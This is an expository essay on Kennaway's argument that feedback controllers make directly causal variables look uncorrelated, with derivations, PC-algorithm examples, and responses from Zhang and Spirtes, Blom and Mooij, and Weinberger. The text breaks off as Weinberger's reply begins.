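# When feedback control hides causal links: Kennaway's violations of the Faithfulness assumption

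## Faithfulness, feedback loops and the origin of Kennaway's paper

A thermostat keeps a house at a steady temperature by running the furnace harder in colder weather. Suppose the owner logs the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the furnace's output through a winter. The indoor temperature barely changes, and its small changes have almost no correlation with the furnace's output or the outdoor temperature, although both directly affect it. The furnace's output rises almost exactly in step with falls in the outdoor temperature, although there is no direct link between them. The furnace responds to the thermostat, which responds only to the temperature of the indoor air.

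Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argued that in control systems, variables that directly cause one another typically look uncorrelated, while variables connected only indirectly can correlate almost perfectly. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume Faithfulness, which rules this out, so they give wrong answers about any system that contains a working controller.

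### Causal graphs and Faithfulness

These methods belong to *causal discovery*, the inference of a causal graph from data, usually based on which variables are statistically independent of each other. A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. An arrow from X to Y means that Y would tend to change if someone forced X to a new value, so that its usual causes no longer affected it, and kept the other variables fixed. Forcing a variable in this way is called a *hard intervention*. In the standard version of the theory, the arrows never form a loop, so no variable causes itself, even indirectly.

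A causal graph has observable consequences only if some rule links its arrows to statistics. That rule is the *causal Markov condition*, which assumes that variables with no causal connection in the graph are statistically independent. Whether variables count as connected depends on what one holds fixed. The formal test for this is *d-separation*, which Weinberger (2023) sets out in full in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*. A car that will not start illustrates the idea.

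A worn alternator leaves the battery flat, and a flat battery stops the car from starting. Alternator wear and starting trouble are therefore correlated, but among cars with equally charged batteries, alternator wear makes no further difference. Holding the middle variable fixed blocks the path. Holding a common cause fixed also blocks a path. For example, a cold night both drains the battery and ices the windscreen, but on equally cold nights the ice gives no information about the battery. A flat battery and an empty tank each stop a car from starting, and across all cars the two are unrelated. But among cars that will not start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely. A common effect, where two arrows meet, therefore blocks a path unless we hold fixed that effect or something downstream of it. Two variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked, and the Markov condition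 then implies that they are independent.

*Faithfulness* is the converse assumption, that the only independences in the data are those the causal graph implies. Kennaway summarises the Markov condition as "no correlation without causation" and Faithfulness as "no causation without correlation". Strictly, both assumptions concern statistical dependence of any kind, while correlation measures only linear dependence. Variables with a joint normal distribution are independent exactly when they are uncorrelated, so for them the distinction doesn't matter.

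Discovery algorithms need Faithfulness because the Markov condition alone rules out too few graphs. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables has no d-separated pairs, so it implies no independences and, as Weinberger points out, is compatible with any data. A typical algorithm starts with a line between every pair and deletes a line whenever the two variables are independent, perhaps after holding others fixed. That deletion is legitimate only if independence means there is no arrow, which is what Faithfulness asserts. With only two variables, every data set satisfies the Markov condition for the graph X → Y, so only Faithfulness allows an analyst who sees no association to remove the arrow.

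### Path cancellation and the measure-zero defence

Faithfulness has a well-known exception. Let X influence Y by two routes, one direct and one through a middle variable M:

M = bX + noise

Y = aX + cM + noise

The noise terms are independent of X and of each other. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = (a + bc)X + noise, so X and Y are uncorrelated when a = −bc. For instance, if b = 2 and c = 3, a one-unit rise in X raises Y by six through M, and a direct effect of a = −6 cancels that increase. *When Dependence Disappears*, a recent preprint in the philosophy of science, repeats a standard medical example. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor. If the two effects were equal in size, women on the pill would have the same rate of thrombosis as women off it.

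An algorithm that relies on Faithfulness infers the wrong graph here. It keeps the lines connecting M to X and Y, because M is correlated with both, but removes the line between X and Y because they are independent. X and Y become dependent when M is held fixed, as they would if M were their common effect, so the algorithm returns X → M ← Y. This graph omits one causal link and reverses another. Weinberger notes that it is faithful to the data, so the error can't be detected from the data.

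Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines defended the assumption in their book *Causation, Prediction, and Search* by showing how special such a balance is. If a, b and c are the coordinates of a point in three-dimensional space, the points where a = −bc form a curved sheet, which has zero volume (*Lebesgue measure zero*). A point picked at random from any distribution spread smoothly over the space has zero chance of landing exactly on the sheet. In the example above, changing b from 2 to 2.01 brings back some correlation.

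Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, replied that the causal systems people encounter are not drawn at random. Rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people use them all the time. Evolution in particular favours systems whose causal influences balance. Sea slugs that live in estuaries face large swings in salinity, and slugs whose cells could not keep their ions steady died out. The survivors' defences include two ion pumps that together keep the ion concentration inside a muscle cell level across a wide range of outside salinity. Outside salinity affects this concentration by several routes, yet the two are statistically independent over the range in which the animals live.

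Clustering near the balance does not by itself defeat the theorem, because under a smooth distribution the probability that a exactly equals −bc is zero, however sharply the distribution peaks there. Andersen's stronger argument is that exactness hardly matters in practice. If the two effects differ by less than the measurement error, or if the system rebalances within 50 milliseconds and the instrument takes readings every 500 milliseconds, the data look the same as they would under perfect cancellation. The right intervention could expose the mismatch, but choosing it requires knowledge of the graph that the experimenter is trying to find.

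Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, proposed that anyone who assigns a probability to a parameter is treating it as a function of some further variable. Suppose a city improves its roads, expects more speeding, and hires exactly enough police to offset the extra deaths. The planner's decision is then also a variable, but it is missing from the triangle of X, M and Y. On this account, at least some apparent failures of Faithfulness occur because the graph is incomplete.

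A blogger used a Monte Carlo simulation to test what happens when parameters really are random. For each size from 4 to 16 variables, the program generated about 200 linear models. It put the variables in order, drew an arrow from each earlier variable to each later one with probability one half, and took the strength of each arrow from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then ran 20,000 random inputs through every model and computed the correlations. The blogger counted a causal pair as missed if its correlation was smaller than the largest correlation between any two variables where neither caused the other. The share of causal pairs missed grew with the size of the model, and the blogger guessed, with 55% confidence, that it would keep growing until almost all of them were missed.

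That standard is harsh. Two variables with a strong common cause can correlate at 0.99 though neither affects the other, and every causal pair below 0.99 in that model then counts as a miss. The simulation shows that causal correlations are often smaller than confounded ones, but not that they vanish, so it does not affect the measure-zero argument. It is also not relevant to thermostats. Its arrows run only from earlier variables to later ones, so none of its models contains a loop, and none was designed to hold a variable steady.

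*When Dependence Disappears* observes that Andersen and her opponents both assume that violations come from finely tuned parameters. The preprint describes one way they might arise without fine tuning. In a population of predators and prey, the effect of predators on prey growth may be positive in one phase of the cycle and negative in another, and the two can roughly average out over a long record. The preprint says this usually leaves a weak dependence and seldom removes it completely. Feedback control is a far more effective way to produce violations without fine tuning.

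### The feedback loop

A *control system*, or controller, is a device or organism that acts to keep a variable near a set value despite other influences on it.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Perception, or controlled variable | What the controller senses and keeps near its reference | Temperature at the thermostat |
| R | Reference | The value at which the controller tries to hold P | Setting on the dial |
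| E | Error | R minus P, which drives the output | Shortfall in degrees |
| O | Output | The controller's action on its environment | Heat from the furnace |
| D | Disturbance | All influences on P other than O | Weather, sunshine, guests, an open door |

When a cold front arrives, the air at the thermostat cools a little, P drops below R, and E becomes positive. The furnace burns harder, and P climbs back towards R. Once the system settles, O has risen by about as much as D has fallen, although nothing in the loop measures D. Kennaway says it is a common mistake to think that a controller senses the disturbance and calculates how to offset it, since such a device would not oppose any disturbance it failed to sense.

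Two quantities describe how well a controller works. The *gain*, k, is how strongly the controller responds to error. In Kennaway's main example, the loop settles in a time of about 1/k. The *disturbance rejection ratio* is the standard deviation of the disturbance, D, divided by that of the error, and a higher ratio means better control.

The furnace offsets the weather much as one path offsets the other in the equations above, but path cancellation fails as soon as one coefficient shifts by half a percent. The owner of the house can fit a larger furnace or move to a windier town, and the furnace will still offset the weather, because the feedback loop restores the balance after every change. The settings that produce the pattern therefore fill a region of the parameter space, bounded by the requirements that the loop be stable and settle faster than the disturbances vary, so the measure-zero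 argument does not apply to them. Weinberger suspects that many supposed cases of fine tuning are really cases of feedback control. A real planner, for example, would be more likely to watch the number of road deaths and adjust the policing than to solve for the right number of officers in advance.

A controller draws on a source of energy to do its work, so Kennaway does not count a nail as one, even though it holds an object in place against a push. A ball in a bowl shows how the correlations in a passive system differ from those in a controller. Under a gentle, steady push, the ball comes to rest a little way up the side, where gravity balances the push. This is an *equilibrium*, the state a system settles into when its inputs are held constant. If D is the push, P the ball's position and O the pull of gravity along the surface, then at equilibrium both P and O are proportional to D, so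 every causal link shows up as a correlation. In Kennaway's main example, by contrast, a constant disturbance leaves O proportional to D but P exactly at its reference.

Not every controller is that good. The Watt governor regulates a steam engine with a pair of spinning weights that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and so close the steam valve. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, stresses that the governor does not hold the speed constant, because a heavier load leaves the engine running slightly slower. A device like this still behaves slightly like the ball, and whether P looks uncorrelated with D depends on whether other variation is large enough to hide that small offset.

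### From a forum post to a book chapter

The argument began on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, with Kennaway's post *Causality does not imply correlation*. The post gave the example of a randomly wandering voltage across a capacitor. The voltage wholly determines the current but has zero correlation with it. Some readers objected that correlation was too narrow a measure, and others that the voltage at one instant does not fix the current at that instant. Kennaway also promised a sequel about three variables, A, B and C, in which the correlation between A and C would be below −0.99 and neither would correlate with B. A reader worked out in the comments, and Kennaway confirmed, that A was a disturbance, B the error and C the output of a feedback controller.

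Both examples went into the manuscript, which is dated 17 June 2013 and which Kennaway posted to the preprint server arXiv in May 2015. A later version, Kennaway (2020), is chapter 4 of *The Interdisciplinary Handbook of Perceptual Control Theory*, edited by Warren Mansell for Academic Press. Its abstract is nearly the same, but it makes the claim about zero correlations between variables more precise by describing the variables as "directly" rather than "strongly" causally connected.

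The handbook's subject is the work of William T. Powers, from whom Kennaway takes the Test for the Controlled Variable, a way of detecting controllers by disturbing them. Perceptual control theory holds that organisms behave in order to control what they perceive of themselves and their surroundings. A driver in a gusty wind turns the wheel to keep the car looking centred in its lane, so the hand movements vary with the wind while the view through the windscreen hardly changes. A psychologist who treated the view as stimulus and the movements as response, and correlated the two, would learn almost nothing about how the driver steers. Kennaway credits Powers with showing this by experiment in 1978. The mathematics holds for a thermostat whether or not Powers was right about people, but if he was, most records of human and animal behaviour are records of controllers.

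## Working out which correlations a controller produces

Kennaway's main controller changes its output at a rate proportional to the error. Many of the correlations it produces therefore follow from the fact that any bounded quantity is uncorrelated with its own rate of change over a long enough record.

### A quantity and its rate of change

Let x be a smoothly varying quantity, recorded from time a to time b, that ends where it began. Its average rate of change is zero, so the covariance of x and dx/dt is just the time average of their product. Since x·dx/dt is the derivative of x²/2, that average is

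(x(b)² − x(a)²) / 2(b − a)

which is also zero. If x does not return to its starting point but stays within fixed bounds, the top of this fraction stays bounded while the bottom grows with the length of the record. The covariance then tends to zero, and so does the correlation, unless the fluctuations themselves die out. Kennaway proves both versions in an appendix. Some restriction on x is necessary, because the exponential function eᵗ equals its own derivative and so correlates perfectly with it.

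The same thing happens in monthly steps with a bank account. Suppose it opens at £1,000 and holds £3,000, £2,000 and £1,000 at the end of the next three months. Net income is +£2,000, −£1,000 and −£1,000, and the average balances, midway between opening and closing, are £2,000, £2,500 and £1,500. Multiplying each month's net income by its average balance gives 4 million, −2.5 million and −1.5 million, which add up to zero. Only net income changes the balance, but the two are uncorrelated for anyone whose balance neither rises nor falls in the long run.

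In Kennaway's capacitor example, a laboratory power supply sets the voltage V, and the current is I = C·dV/dt, where C is the capacitance. An operator can make the current follow any smooth curve by turning the voltage dial, so the voltage causes the current. Their correlation is still zero, whatever the waveform. There is only one causal link here, so the zero correlation can't come from two causal paths cancelling. Some power supplies can set the current instead. The current then causes the voltage, but the equation is the same, so even a perfect record of both would not show which one causes the other.

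### Why slow sampling hides the link completely

Correlation detects only linear relationships, so other statistics can sometimes find a link that it misses. If the voltage is a sine wave, a plot of current against voltage traces an ellipse, so the relationship is visible. *Mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, would also detect it.

It fails for a voltage that wanders at random. Kennaway generated one by smoothing white noise over a window one time unit long. The voltage and current at any instant then have a joint normal distribution, so their zero correlation makes them fully independent, as *Counting of level crossings for inertial random processes* (2023) notes. One simultaneous reading of V and I therefore carries no mutual information, even with a very fast instrument. The capacitor can be detected only from a sequence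 of readings, because the voltage rises between two close readings when the current is positive. Readings more than one unit apart depend on separate stretches of noise, so each is independent of the last, and no statistic can recover the relationship from those readings alone.

Steve Rayhawk, a commenter on *Causality does not imply correlation*, objected that this argument confuses a whole waveform with its value at one instant. The voltage waveform determines the current waveform, and the two are perfectly correlated. But the voltage at noon does not determine the current at noon, which also depends on the voltage just before noon. Another commenter, JGWeissman, said that in closely spaced data the current would have a weak negative correlation with the voltage a moment earlier, a weak positive one with the voltage a moment later, and a strong positive one with the difference between them.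 Kennaway replied that this restores the link between causation and correlation "only trivially". He argued that any effect correlates with the right function of its cause, but an analyst who knew which function to compute would already have guessed the answer.

The same objection came up in a discussion of a more recent essay, *Correlation Does in Fact Imply Causation*. A commenter proposed treating a quantity at each time as a separate variable, which unrolls any loop into a graph without cycles. Rayhawk and this commenter are right about what the causal graph should look like, but their graph helps an analyst only if the gap between readings is shorter than the time over which the signal stays correlated with itself. In data sampled less often, the variables that would reveal the link are missing.

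### Example 1: an integrating controller

The main example has two equations:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

The reference R is fixed at 0 and the gain k is 100 per second. Suppose D jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. P jumps to 1 as well, and O starts to fall at 100 units per second. After 0.01 seconds, 37% of the error remains, and after 0.05 seconds less than 1%. P ends up back at 0, while O settles at R − D, which is −1. (A later passage in Kennaway's paper gives the steady output as zero, but only the error is zero.)

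Kennaway ran this controller for 1,000 simulated seconds in steps of 0.001 seconds. D varied smoothly with a standard deviation of 1, and its values a second or more apart were independent.

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| O and P | In both directions | 0.002 |
| P and D | From D to P | 0.043 |
| O and D | None | −0.999 |

The disturbance rejection ratio was 23.2. Kennaway reports all these figures as simulation results without deriving them, but the three correlations can be derived from the rejection ratio in a few lines.

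With R = 0, the first equation becomes dO/dt = −kP. P is therefore proportional to the rate of change of O, and since O stays within bounds, the correlation between O and P is exactly zero in the long run. The simulated correlation is 0.002 because the time step and the run are finite.

To find the correlation between P and D, we can rewrite the second equation as D = P − O. Since Cov(P, O) is zero, Cov(P, D) = Var(P) − Cov(P, O) = Var(P). Dividing by the standard deviations σ(P) and σ(D) gives a correlation of σ(P)/σ(D). With R = 0 the error is −P, so the correlation is one over the rejection ratio, or 1/23.2 = 0.043.

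The same substitution gives Cov(O, D) = −Var(O), so the correlation between O and D is −σ(O)/σ(D). Because O and P are uncorrelated, Var(D) = Var(P) + Var(O), and the correlation equals −√(1 − 1/23.2²), or −0.999. These formulas hold for this controller at any gain, so they also give the correlations for better and worse control:

| Rejection ratio | O and P | P and D | O and D |
|---|---|---|---|
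| 1.1 | 0 | 0.91 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.87 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.98 |
| 23.2 | 0 | 0.043 | −0.999 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.010 | −0.99995 |

D can affect O strongly through P, even though P correlates with neither, because O depends on the whole history of P, not just its current value. Each error is tiny, but the controller adds them up until the total matches the disturbance. In an ordinary chain of linear effects, the correlation between D and O would instead be the product of the correlations along the way, which is almost zero here.

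Kennaway also tried adding a delay between the output and its effect on P, as when a heated fluid has to travel down a pipe. The controller is stable only if its gain is below roughly one over the delay, so at a gain of 100 the delay must be under about 0.01 seconds. Within that limit the correlations barely change, even between lagged and unlagged variables.

### Would more data reveal the missing correlations?

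Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 in these simulations as statistically insignificant. This threshold is high for a million samples because successive samples of a smooth signal are nearly identical. To measure the effect of this, Kennaway generated 1,000 pairs of independent signals like D. Their correlations had a standard deviation of 0.023, about half the threshold, compared with 0.001 for a million independent samples. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes a standard correction that converts this variance into an effective sample size. By that formula, the million samples are equivalent to about 1,900 independent ones. Increasing the effective sample size requires a longer record, because sampling faster adds almost no new information.

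The derivation shows that the correlation of 0.043 is real, even though it is indistinguishable from zero by this standard. Kennaway's runs also suggest this, because the figures change between runs only in the third decimal place, while a chance correlation with a standard deviation of 0.023 would change in the second. The threshold is also probably too strict for this pair, because Kennaway calibrated it on two signals as slow as D. P fluctuates faster, which makes large chance correlations less likely.

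The paper's central claim is that its zero correlations would stay zero if the parameters changed slightly or more data were collected. This is true of the correlation between O and P at any gain. But the correlation between P and D changes with the gain, and a record four times as long would lower the threshold to about 0.025, well below 0.043. The abstract of Kennaway's 2020 chapter still describes the patterns of correlation as unchanged when the parameters vary, which is true only of the rounded values.

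The practical problem remains, because the amount of data needed grows with the square of the rejection ratio. For a controller with a ratio of 100 facing the same disturbance, the correlation between P and D is 0.01, and lowering the threshold to that value would take about seven hours of data.

The exact zero correlation between O and P depends on the controller being a perfect integrator. Suppose the output also leaks away with a time constant of one second, so that dO/dt = −kP − O. The long-run average of O·dO/dt is still zero, which now implies that Cov(O, P) = −Var(O)/k. For Kennaway's disturbance, the correlation between O and P is then about −0.23, and the correlation between P and D is about 0.27. Raising the gain makes P move less, but the correlation between O and P hardly changes, and the one between P and D falls only to about 0.23. This is because the leak leaves a small error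 proportional to D, like the offset in Watt's governor, and a correlation coefficient does not depend on the size of the error. Good control by itself therefore keeps P's movements small but does not guarantee correlations near zero. With a time constant of ten seconds, the correlation between O and P shrinks to about −0.02 and the one between P and D to about 0.07. Near-zero correlations therefore occur over a range of leaky controllers, as long as the leak is slow compared with the disturbance, but the exact zero requires a controller with no leak.

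### Varying the reference and hiding part of the disturbance

In Example 2 the reference R also varies, in the same way as D but independently of it, as if someone kept turning the thermostat's dial. P now follows R almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.998, so O must be roughly R − D. Since R and D contribute equally to O, its correlation with each should have a magnitude of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The simulation gave 0.717 for R and −0.718 for D, slightly larger in magnitude because R and D happened to have a correlation of −0.032 in that run.

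The correlation that is exactly zero is now the one between O and the error E, because dO/dt = kE. Its simulated value was −0.002. O correlates substantially with every variable except E, the only one that directly drives it. R and D each have a small correlation with E, about 0.03 in size, for the same reason that P and D had one in Example 1. Of the four large correlations in this system, only the one between O and P corresponds to a direct causal link.

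An analyst who adds up the influences on P can still find a low correlation with P if a small part of them is unmeasured. In Example 1, O + D equals P by definition, so their correlation is 1. In Example 3, Kennaway split the disturbance into a measured part D₀ and an unmeasured part D₁, which had a tenth of the total variance. The correlation between O + D₀ and P was only 0.132.

The drop occurs because D₁ varied about seven times as much as P, with standard deviations of 0.318 and 0.046. The sum O + D₀ equals P − D₁, so it mostly tracks D₁, the unmeasured disturbance, and correlates with it at −0.990. Better control makes P vary even less, which further weakens its correlation with the sum.

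### Example 4: a proportional controller

Some controllers set the output itself, rather than its rate of change, in proportion to the error. Example 4 pairs such a controller with an environment that accumulates its effects:

O = k(R − P)

P = D_P + ∫(O + D_O) dt

Roughly speaking, a simple cruise control sets the engine's force according to the gap between the desired speed and the speedometer reading, and that force changes the car's speed over time. D_O would be a hill, which adds to or subtracts from the engine's force, and D_P would be a drift in the speedometer.

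O and E correlate perfectly here because O is just k times E. P follows R at 0.997. O correlates with D_O at −0.527, but its correlations with P, R and D_P are all below 0.05 in size. The derivative theorem explains these near-zeros. Differentiating the second equation, and replacing P with R because control is tight, gives

O ≈ dR/dt − dD_P/dt − D_O

so O contains the rates of change of R and D_P, which are uncorrelated with R and D_P themselves. It contains D_O directly. If the three terms were equally large, the correlation between O and D_O would be −1/√3, or −0.58, which is not far from the simulated value.

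Kennaway describes the reference in this example as constant, but the reported correlations include R, so it must have varied. If R were constant, O = k(R − P) would make the correlation between O and P exactly −1. With precise enough measurements, an analyst will therefore find a perfect correlation between O and P in a proportional controller with a fixed reference, but none in an integrating controller.

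However, the error may be too small to detect even when the output it drives is obvious. Under a constant D_O, the output settles at −D_O and the error at −D_O/k, so at a gain of k = 100 the error is a hundredth of the output.

### Example 5: disturbances faster than the controller

In the first four examples, the disturbances vary over about a second and the controller settles in a hundredth of that time. For Example 5, Kennaway cut the gain to 1, which gives a settling time of one second, and made the random signals vary over a tenth of a second, so the controller can no longer keep up with them.

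In this version of Example 1, P mostly follows D. O and P remain uncorrelated, because P is proportional to the rate of change of O however well the controller works. Kennaway also treats O and D as uncorrelated, but the formula −σ(O)/σ(D) gives a weak correlation of roughly −0.2 for signals this fast, which approaches zero as the disturbance gets faster. Kennaway found no correlation between O and any other variable in the fast versions of Examples 2 and 3, or between D_O and any other variable in the fast version of Example 4.

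Disturbances of intermediate speed produce a mixture of the slow and fast patterns. The table of rejection ratios above shows this mixture for a single integrating controller with a fixed reference. Many real systems stack controllers, with the output of one setting the reference of a faster one, so the same disturbance can be slow for one loop and fast for another. Kennaway expects rapid disturbances to make the correlations in such systems "merely confusing".

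## Running causal discovery on data from a controlled system

Suppose an analyst records D, P and O from Example 1 without knowing that they belong to a controller, and runs the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery. The algorithm first deletes the line between any two variables that are independent, either outright or with other variables held fixed. Zhang and Spirtes (2008), in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, describe how it then chooses directions for the remaining lines. It looks for chains X – Y – Z with no line between X and Z. If it found X and Z independent without holding Y fixed, it treats Y as a common effect and points both arrows at Y.

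### The PC algorithm on Example 1

Kennaway did not run the algorithm on this example, but with three variables it is easy to do by hand. With unlimited data, the steps are:

1. O and P have zero correlation, so the line between them goes.
2. O and D correlate at −0.999, so their line stays. Holding P fixed makes the correlation exactly −1, because P = O + D.
3. P and D correlate at only 0.043, but unlimited data distinguish this from zero, so their line stays too. Holding O fixed raises the correlation to 1.
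4. The chain O – D – P remains. O and P were independent with nothing held fixed, so the algorithm returns O → D ← P.

The real graph is D → P ⇄ O. The algorithm removed both arrows between P and O, reversed the arrow from D to P, and added one from O to D. For the house, its graph would show the furnace and the indoor temperature determining the weather.

The data are consistent with the graph O → D ← P, which implies that O and P are independent but become dependent once D is fixed. Its equation for D, D = P − O, is the real equation for P rearranged. Kennaway remarks that the data from each of the examples are faithful to some causal graph but never to the real one, as is the case here. The quality of control makes no difference, because O and P are uncorrelated at any gain and D correlates with both.

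In Kennaway's 1,000-second record, a correlation of 0.043 is not statistically significant, so the algorithm also deletes the line between P and D. Only O and D remain joined, and the algorithm can't infer a direction between them because there is no chain. If the disturbances are too fast for the controller, as in Example 5, P follows D instead, and the weak correlation between O and D can go undetected in a short record.

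| Data | Graph |
|---|---|
| Real system | D → P ⇄ O |
| Unlimited data | O → D ← P |
| Limited data, slow disturbances | O – D, with P isolated |
| Limited data, fast disturbances | P – D, with O isolated |

An analyst could in principle catch the error in the third row. If P were isolated, it would stay independent of D when O is held fixed, but the two are then perfectly correlated. No acyclic graph is faithful to that pattern. Zhang and Spirtes give a similar example in which a bell rings with probability 0.2 if two fair coins match and 0.8 if they differ. The bell is independent of each coin but depends on the pair. So Kennaway's remark holds for the exact correlations of Example 1, but not for the rounded ones.

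The PC algorithm misses this because it never retests a pair after deleting the line between them. Running the extra test helps only if the analyst can measure almost all of the disturbance. In Example 3, where a tenth of the disturbance's variance is unmeasured, Kennaway's figures imply that the measured part correlates with P at only about 0.14 when O is fixed. That correlation might not be detected in a record a tenth as long.

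### Why weaker assumptions do not help

Zhang and Spirtes asked how much of Faithfulness an analyst must assume and how much they can test with the data. They call a failure undetectable if the data are faithful to some wrong graph, as with O → D ← P. For acyclic graphs that satisfy the Markov condition and have no superfluous arrows, they proved that every undetectable failure violates a weaker condition, *Triangle Faithfulness*.

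This condition applies only to triangles, meaning three variables X, Y and Z with a direct link between each pair. If Y is a common effect of X and Z, X and Z must be dependent whenever Y is held fixed. If Y is not a common effect, they must be dependent whenever Y is left free. Both requirements apply whatever else the analyst holds fixed. The birth control example violates the condition when its two paths cancel exactly. An analyst willing to rule out such cancellations can therefore, in principle, detect every other failure of Faithfulness.

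Example 1 shows that this does not work for controllers. D and O have no direct link, so the graph contains no triangle and trivially satisfies the condition, yet the failure is undetectable. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only acyclic graphs, because P and O form a loop.

Kennaway tested the condition anyway on Example 2, where P, E and O form a triangle with arrows running P → E → O → P. None of the three is a common effect of the other two, so the condition requires each pair to correlate whether R is free or fixed and whether D is free or fixed. That makes twelve correlations, and six are zero, including one between E and O. Kennaway also tried the rule for common effects and found more zeros.

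Zhang and Spirtes discuss a thermostat and classify its failure of Faithfulness as detectable. Their graph has separate variables for the furnace and the temperature at each moment. Turning on the furnace affects the temperature soon afterwards but not much later, so the influence dies out along a chain and no paths have to cancel. Weinberger objects that the thermostat in this graph affects the furnace but receives no information about the temperature, so the graph leaves out how a thermostat works. The failure is also detectable only if readings are frequent enough to show the separate links of the chain, and a set of simultaneous readings of D, P and O does not show them.

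### Methods designed for loops and time series

Kennaway also surveyed methods that do allow feedback or changes over time. Their assumptions all exclude controllers, and Kennaway argued that this is no accident.

*Discovering Cyclic Causal Models by Independent Components Analysis* (Lacerda, Spirtes and colleagues, 2008) allows loops in systems sampled at intervals. According to Kennaway, it requires that when an equation gives a variable's next value as a weighted sum, the weight on its current value is less than 1. An integrator adds something to its current value at each step, so its weight is exactly 1 and the condition excludes it. But the condition still admits an integrating controller whose output leaks away over ten seconds. That controller has a weight of 0.9999 at Kennaway's time step, and its correlations are nearly as misleading as those of a pure integrator.

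Kennaway's other, more serious objection is that the same paper recommends sampling at intervals long enough for temporary effects to die away. In the capacitor example, those effects are the only evidence that voltage and current are related.

*Learning Why Things Change* (Voortman, Dash and Druzdzel, 2010) also covers dynamical systems with loops. Its results on what can be learned assume Faithfulness, and Kennaway reports that the paper acknowledges Faithfulness fails at equilibrium. The results therefore don't apply to Examples 1 to 4, in which the controller keeps the system close to equilibrium. Kennaway adds that the capacitor and Example 5 violate Faithfulness even though they are not at equilibrium. Infrequent readings of the capacitor's voltage and current look like two unrelated normal variables, so they fit all four possible graphs: no arrow, an arrow either way, or both arrows.

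The capacitor example is a weaker objection when readings are frequent, because a method that analyses changes between readings could then find the link. Kennaway's argument against both papers is therefore strongest when data are sampled more slowly than the system changes, which is common when nobody knows how fast that is.

### The bathtub and the choice of time scale

Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, approach the problem by asking which relationships survive once a system has settled. They study *perfect adaptation*, in which a variable responds to a lasting change but then returns to its old value. One of their examples is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open:

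d(level)/dt = a(inflow − outflow)

d(pressure)/dt = b(c × level − pressure)

d(outflow)/dt = f(h × drain size × pressure − outflow)

The letters a, b, c, f and h are positive constants, and the tap sets the inflow. At equilibrium every rate of change is zero, so the first equation gives outflow = inflow, the third gives pressure = inflow / (h × drain size), and the second gives level = pressure / c.

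If someone doubles the size of the bath's drain, water at first flows out faster. The level then falls, which lowers the pressure and slows the outflow until it matches the tap again, at half the old level and pressure. With the tap running at 10 litres a minute, the outflow settles at 10 litres a minute whatever the size of the drain. Drain size is therefore independent of outflow at equilibrium, even though it directly affects outflow.

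Kennaway does not count a leaky bathtub as a control system, but the bathtub's first equation has the same form as the integrating controller's. The water level corresponds to the output, the outflow to the perception, the inflow to the reference and the drain size to a disturbance.

Blom and Mooij find the independences at equilibrium using Herbert Simon's method of *causal ordering*. It solves the equations one at a time and draws an arrow from each quantity to the next that depends on it. For the bathtub, this gives inflow → outflow → pressure → level, with another arrow from drain size to pressure. The graph correctly implies, for example, that level and inflow are independent among baths with equal pressure. Denver Dash had earlier simulated the bathtub, run the PC algorithm on the equilibrium data, and obtained the same graph.

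Those arrows run opposite to the physical causes, since the level produces the pressure and the pressure drives the outflow. Widening the drain changes the equation for outflow, but once the system settles, the outflow is the same as before and only the pressure and level have changed. Blom and Mooij therefore draw a second graph for causes, which includes the equations as well as the variables. It has a path from the outflow equation to pressure and level, but none to outflow. A single ordinary graph cannot represent both the independences and the effects of interventions here.

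### A test on protein signalling

Blom and Mooij then applied these ideas to a chain of proteins in human cells, RAF → MEK → ERK, with another protein, RAS, upstream. In their model, ERK inhibits RAS, forming a feedback loop. When an outside signal changes, RAS, RAF and MEK return to their old levels, but ERK settles at a new one.

They compared the model with Karen Sachs and colleagues' measurements of individual cells, which researchers often use to test discovery algorithms. Some of the cells had received a drug that inhibits MEK. Sachs and colleagues had modelled the proteins as a simple chain without feedback.

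| Observation | Chain without feedback | Adaptive model |
|---|---|---|
| RAF and MEK are dependent | Predicted | Predicted |
| MEK and ERK are independent | Not predicted | Not predicted |
| Inhibiting MEK changes RAF | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Inhibiting MEK changes MEK | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Inhibiting MEK changes ERK | Predicted | Predicted |

The adaptive model gets four of the five right and the chain gets two. Blom and Mooij caution that the adaptive model's result is not very surprising, given how many parameters it has. Neither model explains how the cells responded to another drug that should have activated the chain.

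Neither model reproduces the observation most like Kennaway's examples. MEK directly activates ERK, but a test found no sign of dependence between them (p = 0.35). The adaptive model might still account for this. In it, the rate at which ERK changes depends only on MEK, so the two would be uncorrelated if all cells had the same constants and differed only because their inputs fluctuated. Blom and Mooij instead let the constants vary between cells. They also mention a simpler possibility, that the measurements came too late to catch ERK's response, since other experiments have found strong correlations between the two.

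On data simulated from the adaptive model, feedback also led a simple discovery algorithm to reverse an arrow. It concluded that MEK causes RAF, although in the biology RAF causes MEK. The algorithm draws this conclusion when the drug makes no difference to RAF among cells with equal MEK. In the real data the drug still made some difference, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the algorithm found no arrow. The opposite test, for an effect on MEK among cells with equal RAF, gave a far smaller p-value of 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁶⁸. Blom and Mooij say this seems to favour their model but that strictly no conclusion follows. The case for perfect adaptation in these cells is therefore suggestive at best.

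### Weinberger's reply

If feedback is as widespread as Kennaway believes, it would seem to be a serious problem for causal discovery. Weinberger (2023) accepts that the resulting violations of Faithfulness are widespread but denies that they are a problem, and uses the Watt governor to explain why.

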